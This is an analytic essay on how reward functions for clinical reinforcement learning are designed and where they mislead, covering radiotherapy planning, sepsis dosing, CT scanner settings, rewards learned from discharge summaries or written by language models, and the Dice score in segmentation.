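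The scores for one of those four patients show how the weights led to this. The clinic's plan covered 97.3% of the prostate, with 70.8% of the prescribed dose to the rectum and 122.1% to the urethra. Before the division by 100, and leaving out the unreported dose outside the prostate, it scores 2.3 − 0.8 − 12.1 = −10.6. The program's plan covered 94.3% and kept both organs within their limits, so it scores 5 × −0.7 = −3.5. The factor of five increases the penalty for a coverage shortfall but doesn't rule one out. For the clinic's plan to score higher, the designers would have had to weight a shortfall about 15 times as heavily as an organ excess.

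The study has no data on patient outcomes, so it is unclear whether the program's plan would have been better for this patient. The answer depends on how harmful the urethral dose is compared with the missing 3% of coverage. All ten of the program's plans kept the urethral dose below 120%, the limit Wang and colleagues used when reporting results, while three of the clinic's plans did not. But the reward used a limit of 110%, which only two of the program's plans met.

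Wang and colleagues note that conventional optimisation can find the best possible plan for a given set of parameters, but someone has to tune those parameters by hand. They cite a method that solves the problem in 1.5 minutes but takes about 10 minutes with tuning, compared with 5 minutes for their program. Reinforcement learning still requires a choice of parameters, which the designers made in advance for every patient when they set the factor of five and the limits.

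### ARCliDS: multiplying the aims

A designer can also multiply two aims instead of adding them. Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)*, built a program that recommends how to change the daily radiation dose partway through treatment, when doctors can see how the tumour is responding. The basic reward is

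r = tcp · (1 − ntcp)

where tcp is the probability of controlling the tumour and ntcp is the probability of complications in normal tissue. If the two events are independent for a given patient and dose, r is the probability that the patient is cured locally without complications. This is easy to explain to a doctor and needs no λ.

The formula still implies a trade-off between tumor control and complications. A dose with 90% control and 40% complications has a reward of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, as does a dose with 60% control and 10% complications. A patient who would accept lung inflammation to be rid of the cancer would prefer the first dose. The formula also gives 100% control with 100% complications a reward of zero, the same as no control at all.

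The trade-off between control and complications also changes with the dose. One more percentage point of complication risk cancels out 1.5 points of control when control is 90% and complication risk is 40%, but only 0.67 points when they are 60% and 10%.

Multiplication does have one technical advantage, because it can select some options that no weighted sum would. Suppose three doses score (0.9, 0.4), (0.62, 0.62) and (0.4, 0.9) on control and freedom from complications. A weighted sum always ranks the first or third dose highest, whatever the weights. The product ranks the middle dose highest, at 0.38 against 0.36 for each of the others.

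Niraula and colleagues added bonuses for reaching clinical goals. In lung cancer, the program earns 2 extra points if tumour control exceeds 70% and complications stay below 17.2%, or 1 extra point if control exceeds 50% and complications stay below 50%. The two doses that tied at 0.54 still tie, because both earn 1 extra point. Near the threshold for a bonus, a small increase in complications can outweigh a large gain in tumour control. A dose with 71% control and 17% complications earns 2.59, whereas one with 95% control and 18% complications earns 1.78.

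Niraula and colleagues had detailed clinical trial data on 67 lung cancer patients and 71 liver cancer patients. They trained networks to predict both probabilities from the dose and 13 characteristics of each patient. They then generated 10,000 artificial patients, trained the dosing program on 4,000 of them, and tested it on the real patients. Its recommendations typically differed from the doctors' doses by 0.61 Gy per session in lung cancer and 2.96 Gy in liver cancer.

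The researchers could not observe what would have happened under the recommended doses, so they graded the recommendations by a rule. A higher dose counted as good if the tumour had come back without complications, and a lower dose counted as good if complications had occurred. By this standard, 74% of the recommendations for lung patients with bad outcomes were improvements, but only 30% of those for liver patients were. The rule itself involves a value judgement, because a lower dose also counted as good for patients who had both complications and a recurrence, although less radiation would make tumour control even less likely.

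In the liver data, only one tumour was not controlled and only seven patients had complications. With so few events, errors in the predicted probabilities may matter more than how the reward combines them. The program also failed to reach the original liver goal of more than 90% control with less than 25% complications, so Niraula and colleagues relaxed both thresholds to 50%.

### A plan score with many parts

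Head and neck tumours lie close to many organs, so a reward needs many more terms. *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning in Head-and-Neck Cancer Proton Therapy* (Madondo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) scores each plan out of 150 points. The score adds up points for three target regions and twelve organs, each based on how well the dose meets a clinical goal. The reward at each step is the change in this score.

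The program takes up to 15 steps to raise or lower the weights in a sum of errors, and an ordinary optimiser finds the dose that minimises that sum. The system therefore combines several aims into a single number twice, once in the weighted sum, whose weights the program learns to adjust, and again in the plan score, which the designers fixed.

Madondo and colleagues trained a separate program for each of eight patients, using the original scan and two altered versions in which the tumour had grown or shrunk. They tested each program on a scan taken later in treatment, when the patient's anatomy had changed. The better of their two learning methods averaged 141.5 points, compared with 136.3 for a human planner and 120.8 for the default weights. The reward came from the same score used to evaluate the plans, so this result shows that the program learned to raise the score. Whether the plans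 are better depends on whether the score correctly reflects the relative importance of each organ.

In one patient, the program's plan reached 97.5% coverage of the third target, just short of the 98% goal, while the human planner reached 99.1%. But the program lowered the average dose to a salivary gland from 67 to 38 Gy, against a goal of 35. Many doctors would probably accept that trade-off.

Another patient's plan is harder to judge. The human plan already gave the spinal cord a peak dose of 37.6 Gy, above the goal of 30 Gy, and the program raised it to 40.6 Gy. The program's plan still scored 7 points higher because it spared a different salivary gland and the larynx. Many clinics tolerate up to 45 Gy to the spinal cord, so the plan may well be safe, but the total of 137.9 points does not show that a dose already over its goal rose further.

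### Who loses when the total is maximised

Zou, Fenwick and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Based CT Protocol Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning and Virtual Imaging Trials*, measured what happens when λ changes. Their program chooses scanner settings for finding liver lesions, where more radiation gives a clearer picture. The reward is

J = d′ / d′max − λ · (current − 25) / 125

Here d′ measures how easily a reader would detect a standard lesion, and d′max is its highest value in the training data. The tube current, which ranges from 25 to 150 mAs, is a proxy for the radiation dose. With λ = 0.18, raising the dose from its lowest to its highest level is worthwhile only if detectability improves by at least 18% of the maximum.

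Zou and colleagues simulated 63 patients and up to 468 combinations of settings for each. For the 51 training patients, they searched exhaustively for the best settings at four values of λ. As λ rose from 0.14 to 0.20, the average current fell from 127 to 95 mAs and average detectability fell from 4.05 to 3.59. Cutting radiation by a quarter therefore reduced detectability by about a ninth, and a radiologist would need this kind of information to choose λ.

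The averages hide the fact that, among the 12 test patients, the settings with the highest reward used the lowest current for the three whose lesions were hardest to see. One of these three had a detectability of 0.88 under those settings, although other settings at 80 mAs would have given 1.37. In such patients, extra radiation improves the image too little to offset the penalty for the added dose, so maximising the reward means giving them a lower dose than patients whose lesions are already visible. Scanners normally do the opposite and raise the current for larger patients.

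A minimum standard would reverse this. If the program had to reach a set level of detectability with as little radiation as possible, the patients who are hardest to image would get the highest doses. For some of them, even the highest permitted dose might not be enough.

### Limits, priorities and a choice of policies

To use a hard limit, a designer needs a defensible threshold and a rule for patients who cannot meet it. Niraula and colleagues acknowledge that some patients may be unable to reach their goals. The designer also has to decide whether the limit applies to every patient or only on average. Reinforcement learning programs often enforce a limit on the average by adjusting λ during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it while the policy stays below.

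If the limit in the lesion example were 10 ml of healthy tissue, λ would settle at 1, where the 90% and 97% plans tie. The policy could then use the 97% plan for five patients in seven and the 90% plan for the other two. On average, it would destroy exactly 10 ml and cover 95% of the lesion, but five of the seven patients would lose 12 ml. If the limit applied to every patient, only the 90% and 93% plans would be allowed, and the policy would finally choose the 93% plan. Removing forbidden plans before the comparison, as the liver ablation planner does with needle paths, guarantees that every patient stays within the limit, as long as the predictions are accurate.

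A priority ordering ranks the aims without specifying how much of one is worth giving up for another. A strict ordering leads to extreme choices. If coverage comes first, the program picks the 100% plan, which destroys an extra 18 ml of healthy tissue to cover the last 3% of the lesion. If healthy tissue comes first, the best plan is not to treat the patient at all. Designers therefore add a tolerance. A rule that accepts any plan within three points of the best coverage and then minimises tissue loss would pick the 97% plan, but choosing the tolerance still means deciding how much coverage to give up to spare healthy tissue.

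Wang and Chang (2024), in *Automating proton PBS treatment planning for head and neck cancers*, argue that rewards based on weighted sums fail to make reasonable trade-offs when the number of targets and organs varies between patients. They rank the brainstem, spinal cord and optic nerves above the tumour targets, and the targets above everything else, including the salivary glands and larynx. Where two structures with conflicting dose goals overlap, they assign the shared voxels to the higher-ranked structure.

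The method still uses weights alongside the ranking. As in the system of Madondo and colleagues, an optimiser minimises a weighted sum, and the learned policy adjusts the organs' dose limits and weights. Wang and Chang report that their plans spared organs better than human plans did, with equal or better coverage, but they tested on only four head and neck patients and six liver patients. Madondo and colleagues object that the policy adjusts only the structures with the worst scores at each step, which may not work when a doctor must deliberately sacrifice an organ to keep the tumour covered.

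Finally, a designer can train several policies with different weights, or one policy that takes the weights as an input, and let a clinician choose. The clinician can then judge results for the patient, such as 7 more points of coverage in exchange for 7 ml of tissue, without having to set λ beforehand. This takes more computing and more of the clinician's time, and both grow quickly with the number of aims. Trying five values for each of the 14 relative weights among 15 structures would require about six billion combinations. The liver ablation planner uses a formula instead of a clinician to choose from the Pareto front, but the formula again requires weights.

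Choosing from a set of options is easiest when the program makes a single plan before treatment. A sepsis policy, by contrast, recommends a new dose every four hours, and its estimated values assume that the same policy will be followed to the end. If a doctor switches to another policy partway through, those estimates no longer apply.

A set of policies can also leave out good options. Even if the designer trained one policy for every possible λ, the 93% plan would be missing. To include it, the designer has to vary a limit on lost tissue instead of a weight. Maximising coverage with limits of 5, 9, 12 and 30 ml in turn produces all four plans.

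## The case for taking the reward from clinicians' judgements

Someone has to decide how much healthy tissue a point of tumour coverage is worth, and in most of the systems described so far, the engineers who wrote the reward did. Supporters of a fifth view want that judgement to come from clinicians. A designer can ask clinicians what they prefer, or infer it from what they do and write.

In their 2025 position paper *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup call reward engineering the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical records, because medicine, unlike games, has no natural reward signal. They want researchers to benchmark reward designs, publish them, and get credit for them as contributions in their own right.

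### What the designer of a clinical reward has to know

A designer needs to know which end point matters for the patient. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes a man in the Boston records who collapsed and turned out to have advanced lung cancer. He, his family and his doctors eventually decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon afterwards. If the aim in intensive care was already comfort, a reward of −100 for death within 90 days was the wrong measure of his treatment.

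Designers also need to know how much harm a benefit is worth. In *MEDR*, Xu and colleagues print a sepsis reward, written by a language model, that gives each patient a health score between 0 and 1 and subtracts up to 0.25 per hour for each of the two drugs. Two hours of both drugs at the highest dose therefore carry a penalty of 1, equal to the difference between the worst and best possible health, and few intensive care doctors would accept that trade-off.

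What counts as normal is also a medical question. A second reward from the same study, for patients on dialysis, sets the target for creatinine at about 0.21, the median of the group. The unit appears to be mmol/L, which would make the target about twice the upper limit for healthy adults. The score falls as creatinine moves away from the target in either direction, so a patient whose kidneys had recovered to a creatinine of 0.09 would get at most 0.06 out of 1. Normal also varies between patients. Needing dialysis after an infection is a loss for a patient who didn't need it before, but not for one who had already been on it for years.

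The designer must recognise measurements that the treatment itself alters. Xu and colleagues told their language model to leave out direct proxies for the treatment. For sepsis, it still chose the SOFA score, which rises with the vasopressor dose, and for dialysis it chose creatinine, potassium and pH, which the machine corrects directly. These measurements stayed in after clinicians checked the selection.

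In imaging, the designer has to know how far to trust the reference outline. Suppose two radiologists outline the same tumours, with an average Dice score of 0.85 between their outlines. If a program is rewarded for matching one radiologist's outlines, much of any gain above 0.85 may come from copying that radiologist's habits.

### Checking simulated patients against their notes

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 admissions, and simulated how patients would fare under the learned policy. They compared the simulations with the real patients' medical notes. To find cases worth reading, they looked for states in which doctors had chosen the recommended treatment at most 1% of the time, and for patients whose simulated outcomes were much better than their real ones.

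In one case, a woman was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Radiology notes mentioned signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors were gently removing fluid with diuretics. The policy recommended a vasopressor and 848 ml of fluid over four hours, which could have put more fluid into her lungs.

That recommendation rested on six patients, all of whom survived. Doctors had chosen those doses in only six of the 632 recorded windows for this state. The most common treatment was a small amount of fluid with no vasopressor, and 148 of the 161 patients who received it (92%) survived. If the rare treatment had the same survival rate, there would still be about a 60% chance that all six patients survived. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in other states. Among the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended treatment, the most common treatment included no vasopressor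 in 99, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87.

The other case was a man with lung cancer. All five of his simulated courses ended in survival at 90 days, and two of them ended after only four hours. Changing his fluids and vasopressors would have had very little effect on the tumour.

Ji and colleagues traced part of this optimism to the survival reward, which is given at the end of each record whatever the patient's condition at that point. A model built from these records treats the end of the record as the end of the stay, so it predicts that even critically ill patients may leave at any moment. Among simulated patients who were discharged and survived, 52.8% left while still on vasopressors, compared with 4.9% in the training data. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs before discharge. The four-hour windows may have added to the error, because each one records the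 highest dose, even if the doctor stopped the drug soon afterwards.

Two cases chosen for being extreme cannot show how often a policy goes wrong, but reading such cases can show researchers which errors to count. Ji and colleagues counted discharges on vasopressors only after they had read a case in which such a discharge made no clinical sense.

### Inferring values from decisions

Reading cases can show that a reward is bad without showing what should replace it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* aims to find a better reward from the records by looking for one that the doctors' decisions would maximise, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds the policy that maximises it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019) recommends the inverse method because nobody knows the true clinical reward and it is easy to misspecify one by hand.

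In a common version, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the patient's state, such as whether blood pressure is in range:

r(s) = w₁ f₁(s) + w₂ f₂(s) + …

For any policy π, let μ(π) be the list of average discounted totals of these features. The expected return is then w · μ(π), and the program looks for weights that satisfy

w · μ(doctors) ≥ w · μ(π) for every other policy π

The records rarely determine a unique set of weights. Setting every weight to zero meets the condition, because every policy then earns the same reward. The program therefore needs a further rule, such as choosing the weights that most clearly separate the doctors' policy from the others. Potential-based shaping adds to the ambiguity because it leaves the best policy unchanged, so we cannot tell from doctors' decisions whether their reward includes it.

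A bigger weakness is that the method assumes doctors already act almost optimally. Suppose they habitually give extra fluid because it improves urine output, although it later harms the organs. The inferred reward will then give urine output a high weight, and a policy trained on that reward will give the extra fluid too. If the doctors' decisions were exactly optimal under the inferred reward, no policy could improve on them. A policy can improve on them only by treating some decisions as departures from what doctors usually aim for.

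In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that care is often not close to optimal, because skill, hospital protocols and patients vary. They prefer to compare patients' courses without assuming that any of them shows near-optimal care.

### Learning from comparisons

In *preference learning*, a judge says which of two courses went better, and the program looks for a reward that explains the answers. The usual model is the Bradley-Terry formula:

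P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R is the total reward over a course. If the totals are equal, the formula gives a 50% probability that a judge will prefer A. The probability rises to 73% if A's total is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the judges' answers as well as possible.

The method needs thousands of comparisons, and clinicians' time is expensive. Tan and colleagues therefore used judgements that doctors had already written in the summaries they prepare when a patient leaves hospital or dies.

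### A reward learned from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues used records of 25,370 intensive-care stays with sepsis from the Boston hospital. A language model read each patient's discharge summary and graded the course from 1 to 5:

- 1: died after a rapid or potentially preventable decline
- 2: died after a long or largely irreversible illness
- 3: survived with severe lasting damage or close to death
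- 4: survived with partial recovery
- 5: survived with good recovery

The model was instructed not to lower a grade because of dialysis that had started before the admission. It also rated each summary from 0 to 1 for how informative it was about sepsis treatment.

Tan and colleagues then trained a network to assign a reward to each four-hour window from 48 measurements and the two drug doses. For a pair of patients in which A had the higher grade, the network minimised

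loss = w · log(1 + exp(m − (R(A) − R(B))))

Without w and m, this is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability. The weight w is the difference in grades multiplied by both relevance ratings, so clear differences and informative summaries count for more. The margin m grows with the difference in grades, which pushes the totals of a 5 and a 1 further apart than those of a 5 and a 4.

The network produces a reward in every window, but it learns from a single grade per patient. It can divide the total among the windows in any way that puts the patients in the right order. It still has to compare many patients to find out which dose made the difference, as it would with a survival reward.

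Tan and colleagues' last step can also change the ranking of total rewards. They pass each window's reward through a tanh function to keep it between −1 and 1, which preserves the order of single rewards but not always of their totals. If one patient's windows earn 3 and 0 and another's earn 1 and 1, the totals are 3 and 2 before this step. With a scaling constant of 1, they are about 1.0 and 1.5 after it.

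Three clinicians among the study's authors graded 150 of the summaries. They gave the same grade as the language model 72% of the time and as each other 74% of the time, and nearly all the disagreements were by one grade. The model's grades are evidently much like a clinician's. Some of this agreement is easy to reach, though, because grades 1 and 2 are only for patients who died, and any reader can see whether a patient died.

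Tan and colleagues compared the rewards by training a policy on each with the same algorithm. They then measured how far each patient's actual doses were from the policy's and how outcomes changed with that distance, after adjusting for age and severity of illness. The table gives the change in outcome for a one-standard-deviation increase in distance.

| Policy | Days without organ support, out of 7 | Hours until shock resolved | Log-odds of death in hospital |
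|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on discharge summaries | −0.84 | +7.8 | +0.48 |
| Trained on survival only | −0.62 | +5.1 | +0.50 |
| Trained on SOFA, lactate and survival | −0.64 | +5.4 | +0.50 |
| Random doses | +0.21 | −4.2 | −0.01 |

Patients whose doctors' decisions were close to the summary-based policy had more days without organ support and recovered from shock sooner, and both associations were stronger than for the other trained policies. The summary-based policy had no advantage for mortality. In 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, it again had the strongest associations with days without organ support and shock recovery, but by a smaller margin.

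Both measures depend on the treatment itself. A day counts as free of organ support only if the patient is alive and receives no vasopressor, ventilation or dialysis, and shock is defined as lasting for as long as the patient is on a vasopressor. If a policy never recommended vasopressors, doctors would depart from it by giving them, so patients whose treatment differed more from the policy would have fewer support-free days and longer shock even if the drug helped them. The summary-based policy favours minimal treatment for less severely ill patients, so some of its advantage may come from how the measures are defined.

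The random policy gives another reason for doubt. Patients whose doctors' doses were further from the random ones had more support-free days and about four fewer hours of shock, and both results were statistically significant. Random doses contain no medical knowledge. Distance from them is probably linked to better outcomes because it partly measures how ill the patient was, since patients who needed no vasopressor are far from a policy whose average dose is in the middle of the range.

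The definition of discharge destination does not involve the drugs, and the summary-based policy also had the strongest association with this outcome. But the language model's input for grading included the destination.

### Grades given in hindsight

Xu and colleagues object to training signals from sources such as discharge summaries, whose writers know whether the patient lived. They argue that a reward should use only what was known when the doctor chose the dose. This is too strict as a general rule, because every survival reward depends on a later event, and that does no harm as long as the policy can choose a dose without knowing it. Tan and colleagues' reward network meets this condition because it receives only the measurements and doses for each window.

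Hindsight is a problem when it changes how doctors describe the treatment. They may call the same doses timely if the patient recovers but futile if the patient dies. The instructions for grade 5 mention effective management of sepsis, so treatment can get a high grade for a recovery that would have happened anyway. The reward network also takes the dose as an input, so it can learn that heavy treatment is a bad sign, because the sickest patients receive the most. Higher vasopressor use correlated with lower total reward, at −0.30 for the learned reward and −0.15 for a survival reward.

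The grades contain more information than survival alone. Total reward correlated at 0.59 with a score for where the patient went after discharge, compared with 0.41 for the survival reward. Tan and colleagues also repeated the training with the grades shuffled among patients, and the correlations almost disappeared. This rules out an artefact of the training procedure, but it cannot rule out hindsight, because shuffling removes all the information the grades hold about each patient, including any that came from knowing the outcome. A better test would grade notes that doctors wrote each day, before they knew the outcome, and check whether the learned reward changes. Tan and colleagues suggest using such notes in future work, though for a different purpose.

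The scale also contains value judgements that many clinicians might reject. A sudden death gets a 1 and a drawn-out death gets a 2, so the reward is higher for prolonging an illness that ends in death anyway. A dying patient who leaves for a hospice gets a 3, but only a 2 if they die in hospital a few days earlier.

### A reward written by a language model

In *MEDR*, a language model writes the reward itself as computer code. It first selects measurements from a statistical summary of the records, by majority vote over repeated runs. It then writes 20 candidate rewards of the form

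reward = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t) − λ · C(a)

Φ(s, t) = δ(t) · Σ w · S · U

The sum runs over the selected measurements. S, the "survival" term, is higher the closer a measurement is to its healthy range, and w is its weight. U, the "confidence" term, shrinks as the measurement ages. C, the "competence" term, is a penalty that grows with the dose, and δ(t) shrinks over the stay so that late recovery is rewarded less.

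Despite its name, the survival term does not depend on whether the patient lives. The confidence term can lower the reward for a stable patient because the doctors saw no need for another test. With the six-hour time constant in the sample sepsis reward, a normal lactate measured 12 hours ago counts for only e⁻², or 14%, of its full value.

Over a stay of T steps, the potentials cancel as they do in ordinary shaping, and the return is

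γᵀ Φ(s_T, T) − Φ(s₀, 0) − λ · Σ γᵗ C(aₜ)

The policy cannot change the patient's starting state, so it affects the total reward only through the final physiology and the cost of treatment. Two days of shock in between do not change the total if the final measurements and the treatment cost are the same.

In ordinary shaping, the designer sets the final potential to zero, and a separate reward for survival defines the goal. Xu and colleagues use no separate reward, so with a final potential of zero, the policy would control only the treatment cost, and the best policy would be never to treat anyone. They deliberately let the potential define the goal, so the theorem's guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not apply to their design.

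The constants in the sample sepsis reward make this a strange goal. The time factor δ halves every 48 hours and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per hour, so perfect health after 72 hours adds 0.35 × 0.49, or about 0.17. The lowest vasopressor dose subtracts 0.0625 per hour, so three hours of it at the start subtract about 0.19, which is more than perfect health at 72 hours adds.

The formula also has no penalty for death. Suppose two patients start in the same condition. One dies after 12 hours with a last health score of 0.4 before the time factor is applied, and the other has recovered completely by hour 72. Ignoring treatment costs, the final term is about 0.30 for the patient who died and 0.17 for the patient who recovered. The trained policy may not have favoured early death over slow recovery, because the printed code is incomplete and the learning algorithm kept the policy close to what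 doctors do. But a clinician could have spotted the problem by comparing two such patients.

### Choosing and judging the candidates

Xu and colleagues chose among the 20 candidates with three scores, each a correlation between a patient's total reward and something else:

- For survival, whether the patient lived plus the share of time the SOFA score stayed close to its starting value.
- For confidence, how recent the measurements were.
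- For competence, how much the patient's measurements improved, minus a charge for the dose.

They kept the candidates on the Pareto front and picked the one closest to the best value on all three.

Apart from survival, these scores use the same quantities as the rewards they evaluate. SOFA is among the selected measurements in all three tasks, and the reward formula already contains the age of the data and the dose. A candidate that follows the instructions will therefore tend to score well whether or not the instructions describe good care. As printed, the SOFA term also counts any change of two points or more against the patient, so a fall from 12 to 6 is as bad as a rise from 12 to 18.

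Xu and colleagues used the same three scores to select the reward and to report how good it was. They argue that this is acceptable because the scores play no part in training the policy. This addresses the concern about overfitting during training, but not the objection that the reward and the scores share the same assumptions.

Their other main test, as in their comparison of the conventional rewards, was the estimated return under a second language model's reward. In sepsis, the best policy had an estimated return of −12.4, compared with −13.1 for the policy trained on physiological progress alone, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The gain was clearer in ventilation, at −18.4 compared with −24.3 for the best conventional reward. In dialysis, the return was practically the same as with the survival reward. They report improvements of 77%, 67% and 60% over the doctors, but these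 percentages have no clinical meaning, because adding a constant to the judging reward would change them.

The results were similar for agreement with the doctors of surviving patients. Agreement was 27.7% in sepsis, almost the same as for progress rewards, but 66.4% for the dialysis dose, about ten points above the best conventional reward. The dialysis figures varied a good deal between training runs.

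Xu and colleagues also had a language model distribute a total of +15 or −15 over each patient's stay, after telling it whether the patient had lived. In ventilation, this reward did better than every conventional reward, at −20.7, but in sepsis it did worse than progress alone. They attribute its weaknesses to hindsight and may be right, but they did not test a version that hid the outcome from the model.

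### Whose judgement, and how to ask for it

Clinicians value different things, and fitting one reward to all of them hides this. Suppose 60 of 100 clinicians prefer a wide ablation that damages a nerve, and 40 prefer a narrow one with a higher risk that the tumour returns. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the wide ablation a return higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41. A policy that maximises the return will choose the wide ablation for every patient, including those who would rather keep the nerve.

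Clinicians in the discharge-summary study disagreed less, but they were grading outcomes, which is easier than assigning them numerical rewards. Their ratings of how informative each summary was about sepsis treatment matched only 52% of the time. Having language models write the reward does not remove the problem. When Xu and colleagues gave two models the same plain request for a sepsis reward, one model's reward led to an estimated return of −15.2 and the other's to −28.7.

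Asking clinicians to name a weight rarely works, because they don't think in points of coverage per millilitre. They find it easier to choose between concrete plans. In the lesion example, a clinician who prefers 97% coverage with 12 ml of lost tissue to 90% with 5 ml has a λ below 1. If the same clinician also prefers the 97% plan to 100% with 30 ml, λ is above 0.167. Asking whether five more points of coverage would justify losing another 10 ml shows whether λ is above or below 0.5. If the clinician instead prefers the 93% plan to all the others, no weight fits the answers, and the designer learns that the clinician has a limit in mind.

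Decision analysts use the *standard gamble* to compare outcomes as different as death and disability. The designer asks a clinician to choose between certain survival on permanent dialysis and a treatment that brings full recovery with probability p and death otherwise. If the clinician is indifferent at p = 0.7, and recovery and death are worth +100 and −100, survival on dialysis is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. The designer can also ask patients the same question, since they have to live with the result and may answer differently.

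Stated preferences can still produce a policy that nobody wants, because clinicians do not see the resulting doses when they answer questions about their preferences. Ji and colleagues' method helps because clinicians can read simulated courses under the policy and correct the reward.

Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, narrow the range of rewards to choose from. Their reward for taking patients off a ventilator is a weighted combination of several clinical aims. They accept only rewards whose policies don't perform too differently from past practice and can be evaluated confidently from existing records, as far as such evaluations can be trusted. Clinicians then don't have to consider weights that lead to unreasonable treatment. But if current practice is badly wrong, this rule may discard the weights that would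 correct it.

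## Does higher overlap mean a better clinical result?

Rewarding overlap makes sense if masks that match an expert's outline more closely are also more useful to doctors. That assumption can fail if two masks with the same Dice score differ in ways that matter to the patient, or if the expert's outline is itself a poor target.

### What the Dice score leaves out

The same error lowers the Dice score more for a small lesion than for a large one. Suppose a program's mask of a square lesion has the right size and shape but is one voxel too far to the left. If the lesion is 2 by 2 voxels, half of the mask falls outside it and the score is 0.50. If the lesion is 20 by 20, the mask and the lesion share 380 of their 400 voxels and the score is 0.95.

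*USE-Evaluator* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) gives a clinical example of this problem. Early strokes often occupy only 1 to 5 ml of the brain. If a program gets the volume of such a stroke right but places it slightly wrong, its Dice score can be low, even though the error is very unlikely to change the doctor's decision to treat.

When a patient has several lesions, the Dice score depends mostly on the largest one. If a scan has one lesion of 1,000 voxels and three of 10 voxels each, a program that outlines the large lesion perfectly and misses the other three has a Dice score of 2 × 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,030) = 0.985. If the small lesions are new metastases, missing them could change the treatment plan. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024) includes a brain scan on which a program found 94% of the lesion voxels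 but only half of the lesions.

Dice also penalises masks that are too large slightly less than masks that are too small. For a lesion of 100 voxels, a mask with 20 voxels too many scores 0.909 and a mask with 20 too few scores 0.889. This difference comes from the formula and does not reflect the harm each error would cause. The Tversky index lets a designer weight the two errors separately, but like Dice it does not account for their location, so extra voxels in fat lower the score as much as extra voxels in the optic nerve.

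The clinical result also depends on how the errors are arranged. Radiotherapists usually treat a margin around the outlined tumour, so a missing layer one voxel thick may still get the full dose, but the same number of voxels missing from one corner may not. The arrangement also affects how long a doctor needs to correct the mask. Two hundred wrong voxels in a single clump on one slice might take one stroke to erase, but could take 40 corrections if they were scattered along the edge of 40 slices.

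Some scans contain no lesion, so the reference outline is empty and any mask the program draws scores 0, whether it contains one voxel or 10,000. If the program correctly marks nothing, the formula gives 0/0, which software may report as 0 or as an undefined value. The designer therefore has to choose a reward for this case. With a reward of 0, the program does no better by leaving the scan unmarked than by marking a lesion that isn't there, while with a reward of 1, a single stray voxel lowers the reward from 1 to 0.

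A correct blank mask can be clinically important. Ostmeier and colleagues note that when a stroke is too recent to show on a CT scan, the absence of a visible lesion favours a procedure to reopen the blocked artery. They suggest setting a minimum lesion volume for each clinical use. Below that volume, the program would be scored only on whether it correctly identified if a lesion was present.

### What a program should do when it is unsure

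Many lesions have blurred edges, so a program has to decide about voxels that may or may not belong to them. Let p be the probability that a voxel is part of the lesion. The expected size of the lesion, M, is the sum of p over all voxels in the scan. For a mask of n voxels, the expected overlap, O, is the sum of p over the voxels in the mask. Putting these expected values into the Dice formula gives

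D = 2O / (n + M)

Adding one more voxel, with probability p, changes the score to 2(O + p) / (n + 1 + M). This is an improvement if

p · (n + M) > O, or equivalently p > D / 2

A voxel is therefore worth adding whenever its probability of belonging to the lesion exceeds half the current Dice score, D. Since D cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5, and it is lowest for the lesions that are hardest to outline. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, give the same rule for the F1 score, which is identical to Dice when the items being classified are voxels. They also point out that, in the extreme case, a classifier with no information does best by labelling everything positive.

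Suppose 20 voxels have a probability of 0.9, another 60 have a probability of 0.35, and the rest are certainly healthy. The expected size of the lesion is 18 + 21 = 39 voxels. A mask of the first 20 voxels scores 36 / 59 = 0.61, so the threshold is half that, 0.305, and the voxels at 0.35 are worth adding. A mask of all 80 scores 78 / 119 = 0.66, the highest possible. This mask is about twice the expected size of the lesion, and three quarters of its voxels are more likely to be healthy than not. *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation* (2023) gives a few lines of code that find the best mask for any set of probabilities. The code sorts the voxels from most to least probable and calculates the score at every possible cut-off.

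A doctor would instead set the threshold by comparing harms. If missing a lesion voxel is m times as harmful as including a healthy one, a voxel with probability p of being lesion belongs in the mask when p · m > 1 − p. The threshold that maximises Dice is 0.30 at a Dice score of 0.6, which corresponds to m = 2.3, and 0.45 at a score of 0.9, which corresponds to m = 1.2. A program that maximises Dice will therefore include more doubtful tissue around a blurred tumour beside the spinal cord than around a sharp one surrounded by fat, which is the opposite of what many doctors would want.

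The derivation is approximate because it uses a ratio of two expected values, whereas a program rewarded with the Dice score of each image maximises the expected value of the ratio. In *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels*, Nordström, Söderberg and colleagues (2022) note that the two are equal if the size of the lesion is certain, and nearly equal if it varies little. In the example above, if the voxels are independent, the size has a standard deviation of about 4 voxels around its mean of 39, so the approximation is good.

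It fails if the 60 doubtful voxels are a single region, either all tumour or all healthy. With tumour in 18 of the first 20 voxels, the small mask scores 0.95 if the region is healthy and 0.37 if it is tumour, so its expected score is 0.74. The large mask scores 0.37 and 0.99 in the same two cases, so its expected score is 0.58. The program should now leave the region out, and its mask will be about half the expected size of the lesion.

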